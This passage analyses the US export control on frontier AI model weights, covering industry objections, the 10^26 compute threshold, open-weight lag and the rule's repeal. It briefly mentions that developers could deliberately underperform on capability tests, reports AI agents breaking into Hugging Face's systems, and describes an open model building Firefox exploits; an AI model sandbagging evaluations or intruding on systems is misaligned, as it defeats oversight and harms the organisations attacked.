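Suppose a US lab wants to serve European customers from a data centre near Amsterdam. Copying the weights there is an export to the Netherlands and needs a licence unless AIA applies. Because the lab is headquartered in the United States and the Netherlands is outside Group D:5, AIA applies if the facility meets the security standards by 15 January 2026, and the lab files nothing with BIS. If a Dutch company runs the servers and has access to the weights, it also qualifies as a recipient. The deemed export waiver then covers its permanent staff of other nationalities, although the staff vetting in paragraph 18 still applies. If a company belonging to an Emirati group runs the servers, the lab would have to prevent that company from accessing the weights or apply for a licence, with a presumption of denial.

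The same lab could also have hosted its model in Mumbai and served Indian customers from there. India is neither a listed country nor in Group D:5, so an American company could have kept weights there under AIA on the same security conditions. An Indian subsidiary of the lab would have qualified because its ultimate parent is American. Indian companies would not have qualified, so BIS would have kept an Indian cloud company, or an Indian bank that wanted a copy on its own servers, from holding the model. AIA had no rule about who owned the building, but a lab that was a validated end user could have stored weights in India only in a facility owned or operated by a company from a listed country.

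If a French company trains a closed model past the threshold in France, on Nvidia chips subject to US control, section 734.9(l) puts the weights under US jurisdiction. The company needs no licence to keep them in France. Copying them to its own servers in Sweden or Brazil is a reexport, which AIA allows in both cases, subject to the security duties. AIA also allows the company to give a copy to a German carmaker whose facility complies. To give a copy to a Brazilian carmaker, it would need a licence from BIS, which would presumably refuse, even though no American party is involved.

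Users abroad who reached a US-hosted model through an API needed no licence, though earlier sanctions and end-user rules still applied. They could also fine-tune a model through an API, as long as the resulting weights stayed with the provider. If a lab had moved the service to Mumbai to shorten response times, its users would still have needed no licence, but the lab would have needed licence exception AIA to send the weights there.

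## The competitiveness objections of companies and allied governments

Most of the companies that opposed the Diffusion Rule sold advanced chips or rented out the computing power of data centres full of them. They generally agreed that the United States should keep advanced AI from China, but they expected foreign buyers to react to the rule in ways that would help China. Their argument had five steps:

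1. Buyers who cannot get enough American technology will turn to Chinese suppliers.
2. Chinese suppliers can meet that demand.
3. The lost sales will weaken American leadership in chips and AI.
4. Ranking friendly countries below others will damage US alliances.
5. The rule therefore harms the security that BIS wrote it to protect.

The first three claims depend on one another. If buyers would rather wait for American chips, or if China has few to sell them, American companies lose little. The claim about alliances doesn't depend on them, because a government can resent second-class status whether or not its companies buy Chinese chips.

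### Would buyers turn to China?

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in the company's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* in February 2025 that customers in the capped countries, often called "Tier Two", now doubted they could buy the American computing capacity they would need later. He argued that this would push them towards China. In May he told a Senate hearing that the rule's message to 120 nations was that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Seven Republican senators had warned the Commerce Department in April that buyers would turn to Chinese substitutes.

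Microsoft had a direct stake. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than half of it in the United States, and Smith had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, one of the capped countries.

Oracle, which also runs data centres abroad, opposed the rule even before it came out. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president there, wrote three blog posts against it. The first, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), was about a leaked draft and described how Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, had won Africa's telecoms business. Glueck expected AI to go the same way, and Smith drew a similar parallel with 5G networks. But by Glueck's own account, Huawei won its customers with cheap, subsidised equipment, and he did not claim that American export limits had driven them away. The precedent therefore shows that buyers will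 take a cheap Chinese alternative, but not whether a cap would make them look for one.

The caps on chip exports began at about 50,000 H100s for each of some 120 countries, most of which would probably not have wanted that many by 2027. The caps mattered to a few governments with large plans, such as those of India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to cloud companies that hoped to build there.

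In *America Last*, Glueck (2025) also thought the separate allowance for vetted cloud companies was too small. These companies could place up to 25 percent of their computing power in the capped countries together, and up to 7 percent in any one. Glueck divided 25 by 7 and concluded that the limits reduced 143 countries to about three and a half. But that is the smallest number of countries that could use up the whole allowance, and a company could instead have put one percent in each of 25 countries.

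His objection to the percentages was better. BIS set the limits as shares of a company's total computing power, so a company that installed more chips for video games in the United States could send more chips to India, even though the risk in India had not changed. A percentage does keep most computing power at home, as BIS wanted, but it does not reflect the risk in any one country.

BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody could observe how buyers would have responded to them. The nearest thing to a test came in May 2025, when Nvidia and AMD announced major deals to supply chips to Saudi Arabia hours after BIS dropped the rule, as Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports. Saudi buyers evidently still preferred American chips after four months of uncertainty, but it is unclear whether they would have kept waiting under a cap.

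### Could Chinese suppliers meet the demand?

Glueck argued that many weak chips can do the work of a few strong ones, so buyers could make up for slower Chinese chips by adding more. He called this "Mario's Law", after the video game. The argument holds fairly well for work that splits into independent pieces, such as answering many users' questions at once. Training one large model is harder, because the chips must constantly exchange data. Capacity Media reported that users had criticised Huawei's Ascend chips for poor connections between chips, and that some Huawei employees had complained about the performance of the company's software.

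Limited supply was probably the bigger obstacle for Huawei. Jeffery Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told a House hearing in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. Even if Huawei had exported every chip, and each had matched an H100, they would have equalled the basic caps of only four countries. Kessler had no reason to defend the Diffusion Rule, which his department had just abandoned. But Huawei planned large increases for 2026, so his estimate is a weaker guide to the later years of the caps.

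The US government also made it riskier to switch to Chinese chips. On 13 May 2025, the day after the government announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. According to Wiley Rein, BIS considered it likely that Huawei had developed or produced these chips in violation of US export controls. Anyone who used them, in any country, therefore risked enforcement, including companies that bought them to escape US limits. BIS could have issued the same guidance while keeping the Diffusion Rule, which would have weakened the threat of Chinese substitution, at least among buyers who do business with the United States.

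Glueck's positions were hard to reconcile. He supported controls on chip sales to China, and in February 2025 he credited controls on chipmaking with frustrating China's attempt to become self-sufficient in advanced chips. If a larger number of weaker chips could substitute for better ones, those controls would achieve little. And if the controls do hold China back, it is difficult to see how Huawei could soon supply much of the rest of the world.

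He also pointed to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia chips that early reports described as less powerful. R1 was good evidence that China could export strong AI models, which is more relevant to the weights control than to the chip caps.

### Would lost sales weaken the United States?

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, wrote in a January 2025 company statement that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would weaken the competitiveness that had kept the country ahead. He complained that BIS was extending control to technology already common in gaming PCs. Nvidia had a large stake in the rule. Fortune (2025) put its share of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip used for most AI, at over 80 percent, and its stock fell on the day of the announcement.

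The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, warned of lasting damage from "ceding strategic markets to our competitors", in a statement that TecEx, a company that handles technology shipments, quotes on its website. In its formal comment to BIS in April 2025, the association accepted export controls as an important tool of national security but objected to this rule (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). It argued that the chip controls were so complicated and far-reaching that they would harm the industry's long-term competitiveness, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

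The largest estimate of the damage came from Oracle, where Glueck (2025) claimed in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that BIS had shrunk the global chip market for US companies by 80 percent. He showed no calculation, and the number looks far too high, because the United States and the listed countries could keep buying and the capped countries could buy up to their caps.

Smith argued more modestly that data centres abroad let American companies respond quickly to nearby customers and bring in revenue that helps to pay for investment at home. Building them also creates orders for American factories, such as the one in Indiana that makes generators for Microsoft's sites in Poland.

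A cap would have reduced Nvidia's total sales only if the company could make more chips than buyers in the United States and the listed countries wanted. Otherwise, a cap on India would have changed where the chips went and left Nvidia's revenue about the same. None of the companies addressed this, though Glueck observed that demand for AI chips was only increasing.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead told BIS in late April that it "strongly supports" the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it called the rule essential to competing with China and curbing chip smuggling, and asked the administration to strengthen it. Finkle and Smith understood leadership as American companies' share of world markets, while Anthropic wanted to limit China's access to advanced computing. A cap could reduce that market share and still widen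 the gap in computing power, so even perfect information about Huawei's production would not have settled their disagreement.

Anthropic had an interest in supporting the rule. It buys computing power and does not sell chips, so caps on foreign buyers would have cost it little and might have left more chips for developers in the United States. It also competes with Chinese AI companies. But the weights control would have burdened the products of companies like Anthropic and hardly applied to Nvidia at all.

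### The cost to alliances

Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said in May 2025 that the rule would have undermined US relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", ABC News reported. He argued that EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits because they presented an economic opportunity and no security risk. BIS had put only ten of the EU's 27 member states on its list. A French company could therefore have bought advanced chips freely for a data centre in Lyon, but a data centre in Warsaw would have come under Poland's cap.

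Poland and Switzerland had a particular grievance because both were on the list in the draft that Glueck criticised in December 2024, but not in the rule BIS published a few weeks later. It seems unlikely that either country stopped meeting BIS's test, a record of preventing diversion, in those few weeks. Smith wrote that Poland's leaders were asking why they had been relegated. Glueck added that the rule put Israel in the same category as Yemen.

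India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, all capped countries, had a more practical interest because their companies wanted to build or host large data centres. ABC News reports strong opposition from capped countries in general.

The chance to double its cap in return for security assurances would have helped a country that needed more chips. It would have done less for a country that objected to the ranking, because its government would still have had to negotiate for terms that other allies received automatically. This objection does not depend on a forecast about Huawei, and the arguments that the rule's supporters made about smuggling do not explain why Denmark qualified and Poland did not.

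The United States continued to rank countries after the Diffusion Rule. In the Remote Access Rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely places for diversion. It exempted recipients with a US headquarters or parent company if suppliers report the shipments. American cloud companies therefore kept much of what they had asked for in those five countries, while shipments to locally owned companies required a licence.

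### Objections to how BIS made the rule

The industry also complained that BIS had not consulted it. In December 2024, the Software & Information Industry Association published a letter from the Information Technology Industry Council and four other trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), that cited a 2023 executive order on how agencies should review their regulations (SIIA, 2024). On 13 January 2025, the day BIS issued the rule, trade associations wrote to President Biden that BIS had neither published a proposal nor consulted industry and academia, in a letter published by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025). In the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), the association's president, John Neuffer, said he was "deeply disappointed" that BIS was rushing out so large a change days before a change of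 government.

BIS had used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. Glueck wrote before publication that there was no comment period, but BIS accepted comments until mid-May and did not require compliance until then. The procedure was still a drawback for the weights control, which had no precedent, because developers could have pointed out drafting errors in a proposed rule before it became law, such as the two conflicting limits for models built on open weights.

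### What the critics said about model weights

The best-known critics hardly mentioned the weights control. The table sorts six prominent statements by what they opposed.

| Statement | Main targets | On the weights control |
|---|---|---|
| Glueck, December 2024 | Country caps, the list of favoured countries, lack of consultation | Called it absurd, partly because open weights were exempt |
| Glueck, January 2025 | Worldwide licensing, caps, security certification | Nothing specific, but wanted control of frontier model development abroad |
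| NVIDIA, January 2025 | Worldwide chip controls, secret drafting | Nothing |
| Glueck, February 2025 | Ranking of countries, percentage limits, security certification | Nothing |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Caps, status of the capped countries | Nothing specific, but wanted to keep the security standards and "AI use restrictions" |
| European Commission, May 2025 | Ranking of countries, limits on chip purchases | Nothing in the remarks that ABC News carried |

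Only Glueck's first post addressed the control directly. He called it the most absurd idea in the draft. Adversaries could do plenty of harm without the most sophisticated models, he wrote, and China could train its own on the data from its surveillance. Researchers were also learning to build advanced models with less computing power. He also cited a RAND study that found the models of the time gave no meaningful help to someone planning a large biological attack. Anyone building a biological weapon would still have to obtain the materials and equipment, which governments can monitor.

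The RAND finding does not fully answer BIS's argument, because BIS was worried about the next generation of models. Glueck admitted that the finding might not last. His point about Chinese developers is stronger, though it assumes that their models would be about as good as the American models BIS wanted to keep from them.

He spent more effort on the exemption for open weights. He questioned why BIS would control a model to keep it from adversaries but lift the control once the developer gave the same model to everyone. He described the law correctly. BIS defended the exemption on the grounds that the strongest models were closed, but it would have had to revisit that defence the first time a developer published the weights of a frontier model.

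*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the exemption for published weights part of the competitiveness argument. Because the rule did not control those weights, CSIS expected capped countries to move towards open models, and China was the largest contributor of these. DeepSeek had just shown how attractive Chinese open models could be.

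Few companies in capped countries could have afforded a training run of 10^26 operations, so the direct effect on developers would have been small, but the effect on buyers could have been larger. Suppose an Indian bank wanted to run a model on its own servers. BIS would presumably have refused a licence for the weights of a controlled American model, and the bank could have downloaded a Chinese model instead. Huawei needs factories to replace Nvidia's chips, but a published model can be copied without limit. On this reasoning, the substitution argument is stronger against the weights control than against the chip caps, although the companies used it against the caps.

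Two features of the control would have reduced the damage. BIS meant it to cover only models stronger than the best open one, so the bank would have been settling for a weaker product. The bank could also have used the American model through an API, perhaps from an American-run data centre in India. The customers most likely to be lost were those that insisted on holding the weights themselves. In January 2025, Glueck listed banks with on-premises cloud equipment, national healthcare systems and "sovereign clouds" (cloud services under a government's own control) among the customers BIS had overlooked. He was writing about chips, but the weights control would have affected the same customers.

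The certification problem Glueck described would also have affected weights, because the licence exception relied on the same standards. He said no data centre abroad met the main standard, FedRAMP High, because one of its controls requires data to stay in places under US jurisdiction. If BIS had enforced that control literally, American companies could not have used the exception to store weights in Amsterdam or Mumbai. BIS clearly meant the exception to work abroad, so it would probably have set the location requirement aside, but a careful company would have wanted written confirmation.

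### The public comments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) docket for the rule had received 67 comments by mid-May 2025, at least two of which dealt directly with models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American developers need their models to spread around the world because only worldwide use produces the data their research depends on. This is a reason to want foreign users, whom the weights control did not restrict. A developer learns a good deal from people who query its model through an API, but may learn nothing from a customer who runs a copy on a private server.

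Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester who formerly led AI development at a medical imaging company, focused his comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security on whether it had set the compute thresholds at the right level, not on lost sales.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* started from the idea that countries with access to the most advanced models, and the capacity to deploy them widely, would gain a significant strategic edge. If that is right, a government that limits chips has some reason to limit weights too, since a country that obtains the weights can skip the training. Nvidia, Microsoft and the European Commission never argued against this reasoning.

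### Did the weights control fall with the chip rules?

The statements in the table fit that explanation. Chip and data centre companies led the opposition and wanted to remove the caps and the ranking of countries. Smith asked the administration to keep the security standards and the restrictions on use. Glueck was the one prominent critic of the weights control. Two weeks after attacking it, he wrote that everyone agreed on controlling the development of frontier models outside the United States, but he did not say how to do that without controlling the models.

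BIS then repealed the chip and model-weight controls together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the end of ECCN 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule alongside the end of the worldwide chip licence and the licence exceptions. In its summary of the Remote Access Rule, BIS announced the repeal without mentioning model weights.

The companies may also have kept quiet because the control barely affected them at the time. In January 2025 few if any models had passed 10^26 operations, and the licence exception would have let American companies keep controlled weights in most countries. The control would have affected them more as more models crossed the threshold, and developers who did not oppose it in 2025 might have fought it a year or two later.

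## Whether training compute identified the right models

The companies and governments that opposed the Diffusion Rule said little about its use of training compute to identify dangerous models. In the rule's preamble, BIS argued roughly that a model's capability rises with the number of operations used to train it, and that the developer knows this number before release because it sets a "compute budget" before training begins. BIS also argued that only a handful of companies can afford 10^26 operations. It concluded that a threshold of 10^26 operations should identify the most dangerous weights with little burden on anyone else.

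The claims about counting and cost held up fairly well in 2025 and 2026, but the claim about capability, which the conclusion depends on, did not.

### Does capability rise with compute?

The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to a consensus among researchers that performance improves with compute "given a fixed model architecture". This claim is sound. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compiled by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters took 1.2 × 10^24 operations to train and scores 115.5. The version with 405 billion parameters took 3.8 × 10^25 and scores 129.1, a gain of about nine points for each tenfold increase in compute. For comparison, GPT-5.5 is about eight points ahead of GPT-5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, extrapolates from eight Llama 3 models to predict how well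 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should do with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least that well.

A legal threshold, however, has to apply to models that different companies built in different years with different methods. The table uses Epoch's estimates, and Epoch labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training operations | ECI score |
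|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Open | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.9 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Closed | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Closed | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

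Three American companies released major closed models in February 2025. The control would have covered GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored higher than either with less than a tenth of the compute. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the order of the three is uncertain. But based on the Llama figures, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 should have scored about nine points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

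GPT-5 is harder to reconcile with BIS's threshold. It scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the training compute, so OpenAI's new flagship fell below 10^26 operations while its weaker predecessor was above. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pre-training alone if OpenAI had kept scaling up as it had with earlier GPT models.

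Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), attributes the reversal to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute in post-training, largely through reinforcement learning that produces "reasoning" models. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. For example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough, because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

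GPT-5 might still have come under the control if more than ten percent of its training operations had used unpublished data generated by GPT-4.5. Technical Note 3 would then have added GPT-4.5's training compute, for a total of about 4.5 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not disclosed enough for outsiders to check whether GPT-5 met this condition.

### Three ways to gain capability below the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less training compute. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 126. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released two years later, scores 131 and took 2.3 × 10^24, about a ninth as many. Within five months of Llama 3.1 405B's release, DeepSeek-V3 outscored it with less than a tenth of the compute. A threshold fixed at 10^26 therefore leaves stronger models uncontrolled every year.

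Distillation is a second way to build a strong model below the threshold. Technical Note 3 was meant to prevent this, but its ten percent test still allowed a lot of it. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By BIS's formula of six operations per parameter per token, that takes 6 × 10^24 operations. The developer then trains it on 100 billion tokens of answers from a stronger closed model, which adds 6 × 10^22 operations, or one percent. Because that is below ten percent, the stronger model's compute doesn't count, and the finished model stays at about six percent of the threshold. Epoch's estimate for post-training suggests that a small amount of well-chosen training at the end can improve a model a lot. DeepSeek openly did something similar when it trained smaller Llama and Qwen models on R1's answers and published them.

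A model can also do better when its user runs it with more compute, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and expressed their hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model can handle. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 with the same weights when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. This is a good reason to guard weights, since a thief with enough hardware can use as many tokens as he likes, but it also makes training compute a poorer guide to which weights need guarding.

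### Counting in advance, and the cost to developers

BIS's claim that developers can count compute before release was better supported. They plan, pay for and log it, and they know the total before anyone tests the finished model. Outsiders know much less. Epoch's table has no compute estimate for GPT-5.1 or the main OpenAI models that followed it, so BIS would have depended largely on what developers told it.

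Epoch also points out that "training compute" is hard to define when large models generate training data for small ones. Its figures cover only the final training run. If experiments are included, it thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, because the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

The claim that few companies would reach 10^26 operations was true in 2025, when the models in Epoch's table estimated to exceed it came from OpenAI and xAI. Epoch expected many more within two years. But a control that burdens few companies can still cover the wrong models. BIS's example of a dangerous model was one trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, and ECCN 4E091 would have covered it only if its training had also taken more than 10^26 operations.

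### The exemption for open weights

BIS exempted published weights mainly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. DeepSeek weakened that reasoning when it published R1's weights on 20 January 2025, a week after the rule took effect. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 five weeks later, and it scored about the same as R1 despite using more than 100 times the training compute.

GPT-4.5 was weaker than the best open model, or nearly so, and BIS had promised to exempt models weaker than the best open one. Note 2 would still have kept it under control, because R1 had needed so few operations. The same was true a year later. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, so the Note 2 threshold would have been far below 10^26 and even further below the level needed to release Grok 4. If Moonshot had trained its model on a closed model's answers, the BIS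 method might have given a higher operation count, but it is unclear how BIS would have found out.

The exemption is also hard to reconcile with BIS's account of the danger. BIS expected models trained with 10^26 operations to make serious misuse significantly easier. If the first models trained with that much compute were dangerous, R1 probably was too, and anyone could download it. If R1 was not dangerous, the control covered models that didn't need to be controlled. General benchmark scores are only a rough guide to this danger, because two models with the same score can differ in what they know about making weapons.

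The evidence on cyber capabilities is more direct. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch's researchers used the model to turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Publishing weights also has advantages. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A critic quoted alongside him in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The same article reports that the White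 House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models does not appear to cover open ones, so the US government seems to have kept the exemption for open models after abandoning the rule that contained it.

BIS could not have solved the problem by dropping the exemption for open models. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest of them, and an American licence requirement would have been nearly impossible to enforce against files already on servers around the world.

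### How long the control would have protected a capability

Keeping a closed model's weights from an adversary is useful only until the adversary can download an equally good model. Open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, compared with three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. That is how long one level of capability stayed exclusive, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, was still nine points ahead of GLM-5.2.

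The lag in cyber capabilities is somewhat longer, at six to seven months on Epoch's estimate. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two kinds of test of GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to be narrowing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for cyber work at its release, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

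These averages may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The paper acknowledges that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers that may degrade their performance. Some closed models in Epoch's data also stayed ahead for longer than four months. Kimi K2.5 edged past Grok 4 after six and a half months, and its successor K2.6 passed GPT-5 after a little over eight.

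Four to eight months is therefore a fair range for how far open models lag behind closed ones, and the control would usually have gained less time than that. If an adversary would have needed three months to obtain a closed model's weights without the control, blocking the adversary completely would have gained one to five months. The time between the end of training and release adds to this, because the weights already exist and rivals have not yet seen the model. Even with an eight-month lag, an open model would have been as good as the licensed one for the last five-sixths of a four-year licence.

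A lag of a few months between closed and open models can still matter. AISI treats it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an unrestricted model of similar strength. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. A single leak of such a model could end the preparation time for everyone, because thieves can publish the weights they steal. After about a year, protecting a model's weights mostly stops mattering. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

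### Export, theft and remote use

An adversary can gain access to a model's capabilities in three ways. The owner can hand over the weights, someone can steal them, or the adversary can use the model remotely without the weights.

A licence rule directly restricts only the owner of the weights. American developers had little reason to give their best weights to a Chinese rival, and BIS itself assessed that the developers of the most advanced closed models held them closely. The rule would mostly have affected ordinary business, such as storing a copy on a foreign partner's servers or letting a bank run a model on its own machines.

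Because thieves don't apply for licences, the control could have reduced theft only indirectly, by limiting the number of foreign companies with a copy and by attaching security duties to the licence exception. Those duties did more against theft than the licence requirement. The limit on data rates, which BIS based on a six-month extraction time, fits the evidence on open models surprisingly well, because after six months an open model would often have caught up with the stolen one.

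But the security duties applied only to copies sent abroad under the exception. The control set no security standard for copies in the United States, where the developer's original would usually have been, although hackers can reach a server there from anywhere. The deemed export waiver for regular staff also left developers to take their own precautions against insider theft at home. If theft was the main worry, the rule should have protected the original copy first. The duties also depended on the compute threshold, so a foreign data centre holding GPT-5 would probably have had none under this rule.

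BIS left remote use unrestricted for a good reason. A company that keeps the weights can monitor users, block dangerous requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. AISI lists these as measures a developer loses by publishing the weights. However, remote users can collect a model's answers and train their own models on them, so an adversary could have gained part of the model's capability without violating the control on its weights.

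### In defence of the threshold

Supporters of a compute threshold can reply that GPT-5 was an exception. According to Epoch, OpenAI was under pressure from rivals and applied a new post-training method to a smaller model, which took little compute. It had neither the time nor the spare compute to apply the method to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Such savings run out as post-training grows. One estimate Epoch cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. Starting at one percent of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months, and scaling it further would then take as much compute as scaling up both. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Even if Epoch is right, smaller developers will keep matching older frontier models with far less compute, as Moonshot did.

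The weights of large models may also be worth guarding because others could improve them with post-training. If $2 million of post-training can replace most of a $200 million pre-training bill, someone who stole GPT-4.5 would already have the expensive part and could try to do the post-training themselves. This supports the threshold better than GPT-4.5's own scores do, though Epoch stresses that post-training a model of that size takes a lot of experiments and compute.

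BIS could also have lowered the threshold. It would have had to set it at about 6 × 10^25 operations to cover GPT-5, and below 6 × 10^24 to cover the strongest Chinese models of early 2026. BIS had itself called controls at that level ineffective.

Many supporters see training compute as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Such a filter can flag a few harmless models, perhaps including GPT-4.5, as long as a later review clears them. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody then examines it. The Diffusion Rule also had no real second stage. Exports of models above the threshold to recipients based outside the listed countries faced a presumption of denial, and BIS published no capability test that could overturn it.

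The reply about timing is stronger. In January 2025, BIS had few settled tests of dangerous capability to choose from, and even in 2026 the results depend heavily on the method. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on one of AISI's two kinds of test and nearly seven months behind on the other. The horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex more than tripled with a larger token budget, so a legal limit based on such a test would have to specify the budget. A developer could also do badly on purpose or make little effort, whereas its record of operations is much harder to fake. By the summer of 2026, though, CAISI could publish a 21-page assessment of a new Chinese model that covered hacking, software engineering, mathematics and science, and BIS could have used work like that to decide which weights to control.

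## From non-enforcement in May 2025 to formal repeal in November 2026

BIS never had to revise its compute threshold in light of this evidence, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, days before developers had to begin complying, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS left the rule's text in the Export Administration Regulations for another eighteen months, although many reporters and lawyers called the announcement a rescission. During that time, a company that sent controlled weights abroad without a licence or an exception was breaking a binding regulation, even though nobody enforced it.

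### In effect, awaiting compliance, unenforced, rescinded

A regulation takes effect on the date it becomes law. The agency may set a later compliance date, and until then companies can carry on as before. An agency may also stop enforcing a rule without changing its text. To rescind a rule, the agency has to publish another rule that removes the text.

A rule can be in effect and unenforced at the same time, and the weights control was both for most of its life.

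| Dates | State of the weights control | Position of a developer sending weights abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | In effect, awaiting its compliance date | No licence needed yet |
| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | In effect, compliance due, unenforced | Licence or exception needed, but BIS had promised not to act |
| From 19 November 2026 | Rescinded | No licence needed under ECCN 4E091 |

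The security standards for stored weights had a separate compliance date of 15 January 2026, which was still months away when the rest of the rule went unenforced. Commerce announced before 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so developers never had a day when they were required to comply and could expect a penalty if they did not.

### The announcement of May 2025

Commerce published the announcement twice, as a PDF dated 12 May and as a web page dated 13 May. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later compared the two in a legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce wrote in the PDF that it had "initiated" a rescission and on the web page that it had "announced" one. It told GAO that it had begun a rulemaking process and had not taken final action.

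Few readers in May 2025 drew that distinction. A report in Minnesota's Star Tribune called the rule "now-rescinded", and *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, reported that BIS had rescinded it the week before.

Commerce called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. According to Cassidy Levy Kent, Commerce also objected that the rule had created tension with trading partners by giving them "second-tier" status. None of these complaints was specific to model weights, and chip companies and allied governments had been making them since January.

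Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule while its formal rescission was pending, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Wiley Rein reported that BIS also promised to publish a formal notice of the rescission in the Federal Register and to issue a replacement rule later. BIS did not outline the replacement. Kessler described a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, but that description could fit almost any export policy, including the rule BIS was dropping.

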